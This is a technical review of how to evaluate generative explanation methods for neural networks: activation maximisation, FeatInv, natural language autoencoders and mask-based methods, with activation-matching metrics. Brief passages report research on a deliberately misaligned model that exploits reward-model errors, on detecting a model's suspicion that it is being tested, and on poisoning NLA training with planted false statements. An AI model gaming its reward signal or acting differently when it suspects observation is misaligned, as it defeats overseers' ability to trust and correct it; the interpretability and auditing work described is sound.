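# Evaluating generative explanation methods for neural networks: activation matching, human inspection and evidence of rigour

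## What generative explanations are and how they are made

A generative explanation method explains a trained neural network by producing something new, usually an image or a short text, meant to show a person what an internal state of the network contains or why the network gave its answer. These methods work in quite different ways. An evaluator has to know how a method works, because that determines which parts of an explanation can come from the network and which can only have come from elsewhere.

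### Networks, activations and generative models

A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input into an output in stages. An image classifier takes the colour values of a photograph and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. A language model takes a text, split into word-pieces called tokens, and returns a probability for each possible next token. Each stage, called a layer, combines the numbers from the layer before it in weighted sums and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. Each result is the output of one neuron, which is said to "respond strongly" when that number is large. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are mostly right.

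An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. It changes with the input, unlike the layer's weights, which stay fixed. In ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, the last block of layers turns a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 numbers at each, or about 100,000 numbers in all. This grid is called a feature map because each position corresponds roughly to a region of the photograph. Pooling then averages over the 49 positions to give a single list of 2,048 numbers, from which the final layer computes the label scores. In a language model, each layer produces one long list for every token. Explanation methods exist because people cannot learn anything from reading these lists directly.

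The network being explained is called the target network. Its weights stay frozen, or unchanged, while the explanation is made, because changing them would mean explaining a different network.

For an image classifier, the familiar explanation is a heatmap, a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the photograph on which the answer most depended. Grad-CAM, a standard heatmap method, works out which positions of a late feature map mattered and stretches that coarse grid over the photograph. With a 7 by 7 grid and a photograph 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025), in *FeatInv*, object that this stretching relies on a strong unstated assumption about which part of the input a cell reflects, since in a deep network a wide area of the photograph can influence a single cell. Even a perfectly placed heatmap doesn't show what the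 network responded to within the marked area. A bright patch over a dog's head could equally come from a network that responds to ears or one that responds to brown fur.

Generative methods explain a network by producing new content. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes two main threads in the field: attribution, which includes heatmaps, and feature visualisation, which generates examples of what a network or some part of it responds to. The drawback of producing content is that a generative model, which learns from a large collection of data to produce new items of the same kind, can add a tree that was not in the original photograph, whereas a heatmap can only highlight pixels that were already there.

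Such a tree would come from the generator prior, which is what the generating model tends to produce regardless of the activation it receives. Suppose an activation specifies only that there is a brown dog on something green. A generator trained on millions of photographs will still return a sharp picture with separate blades of grass, perhaps a collar, and evening light. Those details look as definite as the dog. Removing the prior does not solve the problem, as the oldest of the methods shows.

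### Optimising an input until a neuron responds

Activation maximisation is a search for the input that drives a chosen neuron hardest. Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-Based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, trace it to Erhan and colleagues in 2009 and write it as

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x} f_a(f_n(x))$$

Here $x$ is an input, $f_n(x)$ is the list of all the neurons' outputs for that input, and $f_a$ reduces the list to the number of interest, which may be a single neuron's output or the average over a layer. The result $\hat{x}$ is the input that makes this number largest.

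The search begins with an image of random noise. The program runs the image through the network, reads the neuron's output and calculates, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would raise that output. It then changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the output and repeats the cycle, often hundreds of times. Engineers use the same calculation to train networks, but here it adjusts the pixels while the network's weights stay fixed.

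An unrestricted search tends to produce a meaningless pattern, because nearly all possible images are meaningless and a great many of them activate the neuron more than any photograph does. Mishra and colleagues note that such results differ widely from the classifier's training data and do not explain its behaviour on real inputs. Researchers therefore restrict the search. Early restrictions were hand-made rules, such as occasionally blurring the image, shifting it at random, or penalising sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new rules and obtained clearer, more recognisable pictures. Every such rule is a prior that shapes the finished picture, so any smoothness in it comes from the penalty on sharp differences.

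Mishra and colleagues replace the hand-made rules with a learned generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, two networks train against each other: a generator turns a list of random numbers into an artificial item, and a second network tries to tell artificial items from real ones. Once the generator is good, the search no longer touches the pixels. It runs over the list of random numbers $z$ that goes into the generator $G$. With $R(x)$ as shorthand for the response $f_a(f_n(x))$ from the first formula, the search looks for

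$$z^{*} = \arg\max_{z} \left[ R(G(z)) + \lambda \log p(z) \right]$$

The first term is the neuron's response to the generator's output for $z$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, is higher when $z$ is more likely under the noise distribution $p$, which should correspond to ordinary-looking outputs. Both the target network and the generator stay frozen during the search. The generator was trained beforehand without the target network, so it can be used with any classifier that takes the same kind of input.

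Their test case was a classifier that estimates whether a 1.6-second excerpt of music contains singing, with a generator trained on pop recordings. They tried 27 combinations of prior weight, step size and number of steps. The worst combination, by their own metric, produced sparse sound patterns with peak energies about ten times those of real recordings, and unrealistically high neuron responses, so a stronger response did not indicate a better explanation. The best combination only slightly changed what the generator had produced from the initial noise. This suggests that the results are realistic, but it also means that most of what a listener would hear in them was there before the search used the classifier.

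### Turning a feature map back into images

Activation maximisation describes a neuron in general, but we often want to know what a network has retained of one particular photograph by its last layers. To show this, FeatInv, a method by Neukirch and colleagues, generates other pictures that the classifier should represent in nearly the same way.

The generator in this case is a diffusion model. *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how a fixed procedure adds noise to training images step by step, and a network learns to approximate the reverse of each step. To make a new image, the trained model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. A conditional diffusion model also takes an input that steers the result, such as a text description.

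Neukirch and colleagues start from MiniSD, a ready-made text-to-image diffusion model that works at 256 by 256 pixels, and attach a ControlNet to it. A ControlNet is a set of trainable copies of the diffusion model's own blocks. The copies receive the new information and add their outputs to those of the original blocks. Training goes as follows:

1. Run a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, through the frozen classifier and keep the last feature map before pooling. For ResNet50 this is the 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers per position.
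2. Stretch the grid to 32 by 32 positions and pass it through a small encoder network, which reduces the 2,048 numbers to 320, so that the result fits the diffusion model's internal grid.
3. Add noise to the photograph, give the noisy version to MiniSD, and let the ControlNet feed in the encoded feature map at several depths.
4. Compare the model's guess at the noise with the noise that went in, and adjust the ControlNet and the encoder to shrink the difference.

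The classifier and MiniSD stay frozen during training. The ControlNet's connecting layers start at zero, so the combined model initially behaves exactly like MiniSD alone, and the feature map gains influence only as training proceeds. Training for three passes through ImageNet took 45 to 60 hours on two graphics processors, and every new classifier or layer needs its own FeatInv model.

To explain a photograph, a user extracts its feature map, starts from random noise and lets the model remove the noise in 50 steps, guided by the feature map. Different starting noise gives a different image. This variation is deliberate, because many images lead to nearly the same feature map and Neukirch and colleagues want natural-looking examples of those images rather than a copy of the original photograph.

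The training objective compares the noise the model predicts with the noise that was added. It never runs a finished image back through the classifier to compare the resulting feature maps with the target ones. Training is intended to produce a close match but doesn't guarantee one, so evaluators have to check for it afterwards.

The prior comes mainly from MiniSD, whose frozen weights encode what it learned about how pictures look. The ControlNet adds what it learned from ImageNet. Another source is the text prompt, which is the same for every image and requests "a high-quality, detailed, and professional image". A setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt influences the result. The prompt needed more influence when the activation supplied less information. Neukirch and colleagues report that a scale of 1.75 gave the most natural images when they supplied the full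 feature map. When they supplied only the pooled version, which has lost all information about position, the best value was 8, and the model could not produce natural-looking images without strong guidance.

### Turning an activation into text and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do for language models roughly what FeatInv does for image classifiers, but their output is English. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code, which in an NLA is ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Slava Chalnev independently arrived at a closely related design.

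Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), written for general readers, explains that the method uses three versions of one language model. The target model is frozen and supplies the activations. The verbalizer turns an activation into text. It receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector, with the activation inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go, and writes four or five short snippets. The reconstructor is a copy of the model cut off at the layer the activation came from. It reads the snippets, and a simple learned transformation turns its final state into an estimate of the original activation. The reconstructor never has access to the original text or activation, so anything it recovers must come from the snippets or its own weights.

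Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a supervised warm start to prepare two copies of the target model as the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Without it, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, because a language model's ordinary training never puts one of its own mid-layer activations in the place of a word. For the warm start, they cut off a large number of text passages at random points, record the target model's activation at the last token of each, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the passage up to that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.

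The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and is rewarded for what works. In the openly released NLAs, the verbalizer writes a group of candidate descriptions for each activation, and the reconstructor turns each description back into an activation. The reward for each description depends on how close its reconstruction is to the original, and training makes high-reward descriptions more likely. The reconstructor is trained at the same time to recover the original activations from these descriptions. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from the style it learned in the warm start. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reward alone does not require readable text, and that the warm start and the penalty keep the descriptions in fluent English.

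An NLA gets its priors from more than one source. The verbalizer is a full language model that has learned how texts usually go, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that it could draw inferences beyond what the activation encodes and describe structure that is not there. The warm start adds further priors. Its prompt asked Claude which features a language model reading the passage would use to predict the next words, and what that model must be "thinking about", rather than asking for a plain summary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. The layout of Claude's summaries persisted throughout later training.

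*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a study from the summer 2026 cohort of the MATS research programme, tested how much of the content also persists, using Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. The researchers added one sentence to every warm-start summary: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbalizer ended every explanation with it. Fewer than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning, 12% of the total, removed the sentence completely. The researchers attribute this to the limit on text length, since a sentence that is the same for every activation uses up space without helping the reconstructor. So reconstruction training removes the constant part of the prior, but it is much less effective against false content that varies with the input. An NLA with a warm start on false statements kept making them and reconstructed activations almost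 as well as a normal one.

### Masking what the network does not need

Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, dispense with an image generator and build the explanation out of the original photograph. They train a small U-Net, a kind of network that takes in an image and returns another of the same size, to output a mask $m$ of zeros and ones. The explanation is

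$$e = m \odot x$$

where $x$ is the photograph and $\odot$ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. A one keeps the pixel and a zero blacks it out. The photograph and its masked version both go through a frozen classifier, a ResNet-18, and training adjusts the U-Net until the masked version yields similar activations and the same label with as few pixels as possible. The training also replaces the hidden region with random content and demands that the label survive.

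In one example, the mask reduces a photograph of an otter to about 2% of its pixels, mostly face and fur, and the classifier still returns the label with high confidence. Masks can be more instructive when the classifier is wrong. When it mistook a wooden toilet seat for a paint brush, the mask kept almost nothing except the decorative print on the seat.

A trained network makes the image, which then goes back through the target network as a FeatInv sample does, so an evaluator meets the same problems. Whether this counts as generation is debatable, since every visible pixel comes from the photograph. The prior is a set of preferences that Suhail and colleagues impose on the mask, for small area, crisp edges and connected regions, rather than a model of natural pictures that fills in gaps. When they relax those preferences, the mask grows from a small patch to the whole dog, so the size of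 the visible region reflects the chosen settings as much as the classifier. They report that, for a photograph of an Entlebucher mountain dog, the classifier's confidence rose once only about 5% of the pixels remained, and they credit the missing background. But the training also rewards a high probability for the label, so some rise was to be expected anyway.

### Three questions for an evaluator

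An evaluator can ask whether any generative explanation reproduces the activation, whether people can understand it, and whether it is faithful. An image reproduces the activation if the target network computes nearly the same activation from it, and an NLA text does so if the reconstructor does the same from the text. An explanation is understandable to the extent that people can draw correct conclusions from it. It is faithful if it accurately describes what the network computes, whether or not people find it convincing.

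An explanation can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cow" because of the pasture, and three people offer explanations.

- One brings a square of coloured speckle, found by optimisation, whose feature map is almost identical to that of the photograph. It reproduces the activation. Nobody can read it, and it gives no hint that the pasture mattered.
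- Another brings a sentence: "The horns and the shape of the head settled it." Anyone can understand that. It is false, and nobody could rebuild a hundred thousand numbers from it.
- The last brings a formula. In a network like ResNet50, "cow" scores higher than "horse" exactly when a certain weighted sum of the 2,048 pooled numbers passes a threshold, and the formula lists the weights. It is true. It also means nothing to a human reader, and it fixes only one fact about an activation that takes thousands of numbers to specify.

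The separations in this artificial example also occur in practice. In early NLA runs without the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some verbalizers degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The gap between reproducing an activation and describing it truly is harder to notice, because the text may read well. Šekrst and Geld argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while giving a wrong account of what the activation does. Similarly, a passport number identifies a person without describing them. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, makes the related point that NLA training scores each text against a single activation and does not test whether it rules out a false rival account.

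An explanation can be faithful to an activation without being faithful to the model's decision. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges claims by whether they are true of the activation, and sets aside whether they describe what the model goes on to compute. In the cow photograph example, suppose the classifier does go by the horns. Its feature map may still record the pasture, and the final layer may give that record no weight. A text that mentions the pasture would then be correct about the activation but wrong as a reason for the label.

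## Stating the claim and designing the test

An evaluation of a generative explanation starts with a written claim about what the explanation should show about the target network. Without this claim, nobody can judge whether the text about the pasture is right, because it is right about the activation but wrong about the decision. Writing the claim down first also stops an evaluator from adjusting it to fit the samples.

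If evaluators don't state the claim they are testing, a good score may support nothing of interest. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines two earlier methods that turn a language model's activations into text. Researchers had evaluated such methods on questions like which currency a country uses. The target model reads a text that mentions the United States, a second model receives the resulting activations and the question, and "dollar" counts as correct. Li and colleagues gave the second model the original text instead of the activations. With Llama 3.1 in both roles, it answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, matching the better of the two methods and far exceeding the other's 38%. Such questions can reveal that a network has lost information about its input, but not that it has added any. Li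 and colleagues call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. An explanation method therefore has to outperform a reader who sees only the input before anyone can claim that it conveys privileged information.

### Four claims and what would refute them

Suppose a method generates several pictures from the classifier's activation for the cow photograph, and all of them show a horned animal on grass. An evaluator could write any of these claims:

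1. The activation contains the information that there is grass in the photograph.
2. The network treats the generated pictures and the photograph as the same.
3. The grass caused the network to answer "cow".
4. The pictures help a person predict which photographs the classifier will wrongly label "cow".

To refute the claim that the information is present, an evaluator would need photographs with and without grass that produce the same activation, since nothing that reads only the activation could then tell them apart. More often, the generator paints grass under every cow, whatever the photograph showed. That leaves the claim unsupported but doesn't refute it, because the activation may hold information that this method fails to bring out. A correct detail can also be a guess. In the currency example, the second model may get "United States" from the activation and supply "dollar" from its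 own knowledge. Li and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Answers based on that text were about as good as the better method's on most question types, so the scores required only that the activations contain the input.

The natural claim for FeatInv is that the network treats two inputs as the same, at a named layer and within a stated tolerance. In ResNet50, identical final feature maps must lead to identical scores. Generated pictures only approximately match the original's feature maps, and a small difference can still change the label if the final layer gives it a large weight. The claim fails if the target network's activations for the two pictures differ by more than the tolerance, or if the claim covers labels and the labels differ. If the claim holds, differences between the pictures also show what the network ignores. For example,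 if pictures with closely matching activations show dogs with red collars and dogs with blue ones, the layer retains little about collar colour.

Testing a causal claim requires an intervention. The evaluator changes the information, keeps everything else as constant as possible, and checks whether the decision changes. If the answer stays "cow" without the grass, the grass was not necessary. It may still have been sufficient, because if the horns and the grass were each enough for the answer, removing either one would change nothing. The evaluator should therefore state whether the information was necessary, sufficient or merely raised the score, and how often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a planned rhyme influenced how Claude Opus 4.6 finished a couplet. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in an NLA text, turned both versions into activations and added the difference to the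 target model's own activation. This worked in roughly half of the attempts, which supports the claim that the plan influences the rhyme, but not that the plan determines it.

Usefulness depends on the task and on what people could do without the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find out why a deliberately misaligned model behaved oddly. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the model's training data. When the agents could search the part of the training data that contained the planted cause, searching alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. The study tested only AI agents, so it can't establish that an NLA helps human auditors.

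The table matches each claim to tests that could support it. Activation-matching error is the distance between the original activation and the one recovered from the explanation. Prediction agreement is the share of cases where the target network gives the generated and original inputs the same label.

| Claim | Tests able to support it | What would refute it | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
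| The information is present in the activation | Change only this detail in the input and see whether the explanation follows; compare with explanations made without the activation | Inputs that differ in this detail and give the same activation | One correct explanation; for privileged information, a score that a reader of the input also reaches |
| The network treats these inputs as the same | Activation-matching error at the named layer; prediction agreement if the claim covers labels | Activations further apart than the tolerance, or different labels | Pictures that look alike to people |
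| The information caused the decision | Change the information in the input or activation; compare with random changes of similar size | The decision stays the same where the claim predicts a change | A low matching error; a true description of the activation |
| The explanation helps a person do a named task | A study with people doing that task, with and without the explanation | People do as well with a simpler aid | Ratings of how convincing the explanation is |

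### Choosing the layer and the inputs

A result applies only to the layer tested. FeatInv can work from any feature map, but Neukirch and colleagues used only the last one before pooling. That layer suits questions about the model's decision because little computation follows it, but results from it do not show what information earlier layers held and later ones discarded.

The choice of layer can reverse a conclusion. The misaligned model in the audit had learned to exploit known errors in the reward model, the system that scores a language model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA on a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had located a feature for such errors, and its texts mentioned reward models. Texts from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned some of its particular habits but never the idea that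 connected them. An evaluator who used only the later layer might have concluded that the model did not represent that idea. Independent earlier work is a good reason for choosing a layer, but having the best-looking samples is a good reason only if the evaluator then tests the layer on fresh inputs.

Those inputs should be absent from the generator's training data, or the generator may reproduce what it has memorised. Neukirch and colleagues trained on ImageNet's training set and tested on 10,000 photographs from its validation set, ten for each class. They also used the validation set to choose the guidance scale, picking the value with the best FID, a score for how closely a set of generated images resembles a set of real ones. Their reported FID is therefore probably slightly better than it should be, and tuning on a third set of photographs would have avoided this. Pretraining is a further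 difficulty, because MiniSD may already have been trained on photographs withheld from the ControlNet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their audit. The NLA's training texts did not include the planted documents, but the NLA started as a copy of a model that had been trained on them.

Unusual inputs help separate the influence of the generator prior from that of the activation, because on ordinary inputs both tend to lead to the same content. In a picture of a cow in a field, the grass could come from either, whereas a swimming pool around the cow is more likely to come from the activation. Neukirch and colleagues tried artistic images that differ in style from ImageNet, but judged the results only by eye. The generated images mostly kept the content, but their style differed more from the original than it did with ordinary photographs. Visual inspection cannot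 show whether this happened because the generator is biased towards photographs or because the classifier records little about artistic style.

### Choosing samples

Repeated runs generate different pictures from the same activation, so a single picture cannot show which details the activation determines and which arose by chance. Neukirch and colleagues generated one picture per photograph for their main scores, which is enough for an average over thousands of photographs but not for interpreting the result for any one photograph. In a separate experiment, they weakened part of a feature map and generated five pairs of pictures, using the same starting noise within each pair so that only the feature map differed.

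How examples are selected matters as much as how many there are. In *Generative Example-Based Explanations*, Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues (2024) chose four face photographs as starting points before generating anything, averaged scores over sets of 16 generated examples, and showed one randomly selected example for each photograph. Random selection lets readers treat the examples shown as typical, which they could not do if the researchers had picked them.

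Random sampling can still miss information that appears in only a small part of a response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 NLA texts mentioned a test. In one scenario, the model wrote down its suspicion in only a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, and the NLA measure was lower than the rate of written suspicion. The "any of 50" rule, which they call arbitrary, also increases false positives. If one text in a thousand mistakenly mentioned a test, and these errors were independent, about 5% of responses would be wrongly counted as aware. An evaluator who expects information at a particular place should name that place in advance and sample there as well as at random.

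### Comparisons and pass marks

A score means little unless it is compared with a baseline that could plausibly match it. Neukirch and colleagues generated images from the class name alone, with no feature map, and ResNet50's top label was the named class for 68% of them. ResNet50 gave FeatInv's images the same top label as the original photograph 63% of the time. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that this level of agreement requires no more information than a class name. For SwinV2, a newer classifier, FeatInv scored higher than the baseline, at 81% compared with 72%.

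Neukirch and colleagues also showed one classifier the pictures generated from another's feature maps. SwinV2 gave 65% of the pictures made from ResNet50's feature maps the same labels it had given the original photographs, a slightly higher rate of agreement than ResNet50's own. They read this as a sign of robustness, which is reasonable if the claim is that the pictures preserve what the photographs show. But the result counts against using label agreement as evidence that the pictures reveal how ResNet50 in particular represents the photographs. Other comparisons to plan for include giving the generator the activation of a different input, though the details of this control depend on the method.

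Researchers should also set the pass mark before they see the results. Neukirch and colleagues describe median cosine similarities of 0.57 and 0.61 as "very good alignment". Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Whether 0.57 is high depends on what two different photographs of the same breed of dog would score. A usable pass mark might be that, for at least 90% of photographs, the generated picture's activation is closer to the original photograph's activation than the activation of another photograph from the same class is.

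When the truth can't be observed, an evaluator can instead predict the direction in which results should change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check whether Claude believed it was being tested, so they reasoned that signs of suspicion should be rarer in real use than in tests and rarer when test prompts were made more realistic. They also expected these signs to become more frequent when they pushed the activations towards suspicion and less frequent when they pushed them away. The results mostly changed as expected. They used transcripts of real coding work as a rough noise floor. Signs of suspicion appeared in 2 of these 50 transcripts, and the rate exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. However, 50 transcripts are too few to show reliably that the noise floor is below 5%.

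When a language model does the scoring, the grader also needs to be fixed in advance. For the audit, two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the automatic grader until it matched their grades, then froze it and used it to score every run. Before the freeze, they had added a clause that gave credit for evidence from the model's internals, which is the kind of evidence an NLA supplies. The clause may well be fair, but freezing a grader only prevents later changes.

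### What general evaluation schemes leave out

Researchers have proposed many general schemes for evaluating explanations, though practice is uneven. Kibria, Lafond and Arslan (2025), in *Decoding the Multimodal Maze*, reviewed work from 2020 to early 2024 on explaining models that combine several kinds of data, and found its evaluation methods largely unsystematic. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Quantus*, present a software toolkit that sorts evaluation metrics into six groups:

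- Faithfulness metrics check whether the features marked as important affect the network's answer more than others. Pixel flipping, for example, replaces pixels in order of importance and records what happens to the score.
- Robustness metrics check whether the explanation stays stable under slight changes to the input.
- Localisation metrics check whether the marked evidence lies in the expected region, such as the outline of the dog.
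- Complexity metrics check how few features the explanation uses.
- Randomisation metrics check whether the explanation deteriorates when someone scrambles the network's weights or the labels.
- Axiomatic metrics check mathematical rules, for instance that the importance values add up to the difference between the network's scores for the input and for a blank baseline.

Hedström and colleagues focused at first on methods that assign an importance value to each part of the input, as heatmaps do, so the toolkit's PyPI page asks for explanations in the same array shape as the input. An NLA text doesn't have that shape. A FeatInv picture could be resized to fit, but a metric would then treat its bright pixels as important, and the result would be meaningless. The robustness and randomisation metrics carry over best because they compare one explanation with another, but the evaluator still needs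 a measure of distance between pictures or texts and has to allow for differences between repeated samples from one activation. No group of metrics covers the generator prior or measures whether a generated input reproduces the activation. Hedström and colleagues also warn that a metric's settings can strongly affect its results.

Another common scheme divides evaluation into human-based studies, which involve users, and machine-centred studies, which use automatic metrics. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, argue that human evaluation alone can mislead if the explanation does not reflect the model. Generated explanations increase this risk because the generator's training rewards natural-looking output whether or not it is faithful. Vaeth and colleagues add that studies with people are slow and expensive, and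 recommend metrics as a first check. However, no automatic metric can establish usefulness to a person, which is one of the four claims.

Many machine metrics alter images in ways that don't occur in the network's training data, which makes its behaviour unpredictable. One response is to build test cases with a known answer. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues review sixteen such proposals for images. In one, researchers paste objects into scenes, such as a dog into a bedroom, and train one classifier to name the object and another to name the scene, so that they know which part ought to matter to each. Nearly all of the 32 explanation methods tested across these proposals produce heatmaps, but the idea should also work for generative methods. An evaluator could generate pictures from both classifiers' activations for the same image and see whether the dog fades for the scene classifier. If it doesn't,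 the explanation may still be faithful to the activation, which can contain information the classifier doesn't use, as in the pasture example.

Vaeth and colleagues designed their framework for generated images. It centres on counterfactuals, which are altered versions of an input that receive a different label. For an original image $x^{*}$ and a target label $y_\tau$, a generated image $\hat{x}$ is a counterfactual explanation if

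$$d(\hat{x}, x^{*}) \le \delta, \qquad p_{\text{cl}}(y_\tau \mid \hat{x}) > p_{\text{cl}}(y_j \mid \hat{x}) \ \text{ for all } j \ne \tau, \qquad p_{\text{data}}(\hat{x}) \ge \epsilon$$

The first condition, closeness, limits the distance $d$ from the original to $\delta$. The second, validity, requires the classifier to rank the target label above every other label. The third requires the image's probability under the distribution of real data to be at least $\epsilon$. Vaeth and colleagues call this fidelity, although it concerns realism, not faithfulness to the network. This condition excludes adversarial examples, which are images in which changes too small for people to notice flip the label. In a test with a classifier that detects glasses, the counterfactuals put visible glasses on the faces. The adversarial images stayed closer to the originals but scored worse on realism.

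The conditions cover the image and the label but not the activations in between. A FeatInv picture may fail on closeness because its pixels differ from the original's, even though the classifier represents the two almost identically. The realism condition is circular. Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so the framework substitutes the generator's own estimate, and the generator's output is judged partly by its own prior. A counterfactual shows only that the whole set of changes flipped the label. If the generator adds glasses and makes the face look older, the classifier could have responded to either. The definition also needs values for $\delta$ and $\epsilon$, but the experiments report average scores, so an evaluator has to decide how close and how realistic is enough.

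## Measuring activation-matching error

An activation-matching error measures the difference between two lists of numbers, the original activation and the recovered one. Evaluators can choose from several formulas, which can rank the same explanations differently because each ignores some information.

### Squared error, cosine similarity and variance explained

Let $h$ be the original activation, a list of $d$ numbers, and $\hat{h}$ the recovered one. The squared error adds up the squared differences, and the mean squared error averages this sum over all the activations in the test:

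$$\|h-\hat{h}\|^2=\sum_{j=1}^{d}(h_j-\hat{h}_j)^2$$

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of the two lists, since it divides by both lengths:

$$\cos(h,\hat{h})=\frac{\sum_j h_j\hat{h}_j}{\|h\|\,\|\hat{h}\|}$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares the mean squared error with the error of someone who ignores the explanations and always answers with the average activation $\bar{h}$:

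$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\|h_i-\hat{h}_i\|^2}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\|h_i-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

The denominator in the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is the variance of the activations. Always predicting the mean activation gives an FVE of 0, a perfect reconstruction gives 1, and a reconstruction with a larger error than the mean gives a negative value.

Four activations with only two numbers each are enough to try this out.

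| Original | Reconstruction | Squared error | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| (0, 2) | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| (−2, 0) | (−1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| (0, −2) | (0, −1) | 1 | 1 |

The squared errors add up to 2.5, so the mean squared error is 0.625. The average of the four originals is (0, 0), and each original is at a squared distance of 4 from that average, so the variance is 4. The FVE is 1 − 0.625/4, or about 0.84.

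The last pair has the largest error but a cosine similarity of 1, because its reconstruction points in the same direction as the original activation but is half as long. The effect of this error depends on how the network uses length. In ResNet50, halving the pooled activation roughly halves every label score, which usually leaves the top label unchanged but makes the classifier less confident.

### Normalisation and baselines

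NLA researchers rescale all activations to the same length before computing the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this to keep training stable. In their experiments with Gemma-3-27B, an open language model, a few activations were far longer than the rest and produced a heavy tail of large errors.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, write out what this rescaling does to the error. When both lists have length 1, expanding the square gives

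$$\|h-\hat{h}\|^2=2\,(1-\cos(h,\hat{h}))$$

The error is then 0 for a perfect match, 2 for an unrelated direction and 4 for the opposite direction. It gives the same information as the cosine and, as Denamganaï notes, discards the length of the reconstruction. In the worked example, rescaling reduces the last pair's error to 0 and raises the FVE from 0.84 to 0.92, although the reconstructions are the same. It is therefore hard to interpret an FVE without knowing whether the vectors were normalised.

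A high cosine can also be worthless. Suppose the normalised activations of a layer all lean the same way, so that their average has length 0.9. Someone who always answers with the direction of that average gets a mean cosine of 0.9 without reading a single explanation. The FVE exposes this: the variance is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, the mean squared error is 0.2, and the FVE comes out at about −0.05. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* corrects the cosine itself:

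$$\tilde{r}=\frac{\cos(\hat{h},h)-c_0}{1-c_0}$$

Here $c_0$ is the average cosine between reconstructions and activations from other inputs. If $c_0$ is 0.9, a raw cosine of 0.95 becomes a corrected score of 0.5. A released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B had a corrected score of 0.84 on ordinary web text.

Ranking texts by their reconstruction error avoids the problem of scale. Denamganaï used an NLA's reconstructor to compare the text for each activation, across 40 conversations, with eight texts written for other conversations. The reconstruction from the correct text was closer to the activation in all 320 comparisons. When the other text differed from the correct one in only a single claim, the reconstructor did little better than chance.

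Comparing the FVE of two networks is also difficult because each network has its own variance. An error of 0.2 gives an FVE of 0.6 if the variance is 0.5, but 0.75 if the variance is 0.8. Blasi Núñez and colleagues faced this problem when they tested whether an NLA trained for one model also works on fine-tuned versions of it (copies that have been trained further). They computed the average and the variance once, from the original model's activations on neutral prompts, and used the same values for every version. Differences in FVE then come only from differences in error. However, an FVE of 0 no longer corresponds to guessing the fine-tuned model's own average.

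They also measured how far fine-tuning moved each activation by dividing the squared distance between the two models' activations by the same variance. A value of 1 means that fine-tuning moved an activation about as far as activations on neutral prompts typically differ from one another. Lightly fine-tuned versions of four models lost little FVE, and the drop was noticeable only for the largest, which has 70 billion parameters.

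### Why a small distance can change the label

Suppose a classifier chooses its label by the sign of the first number in the activation. The original activation is (0.2, 3).

- One explanation leads to (−0.1, 3). The squared error is 0.09, and the label flips.
- Another leads to (0.2, 1). The squared error is 4, more than forty times as large, and the label stays the same.

Cosine similarity makes the same mistake, at 0.995 for the reconstruction that flips the label and 0.991 for the one that doesn't.

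The reason is that a decision depends on some directions in the activation and not on others. In ResNet50, each label's score is a weighted sum of the pooled activation plus a constant. Let $w_A$ and $w_B$ be the weights for two labels, and let $g$ be the lead of label A over label B. Replacing $h$ with $\hat{h}$ changes the lead by

$$(w_A-w_B)\cdot(\hat{h}-h)$$

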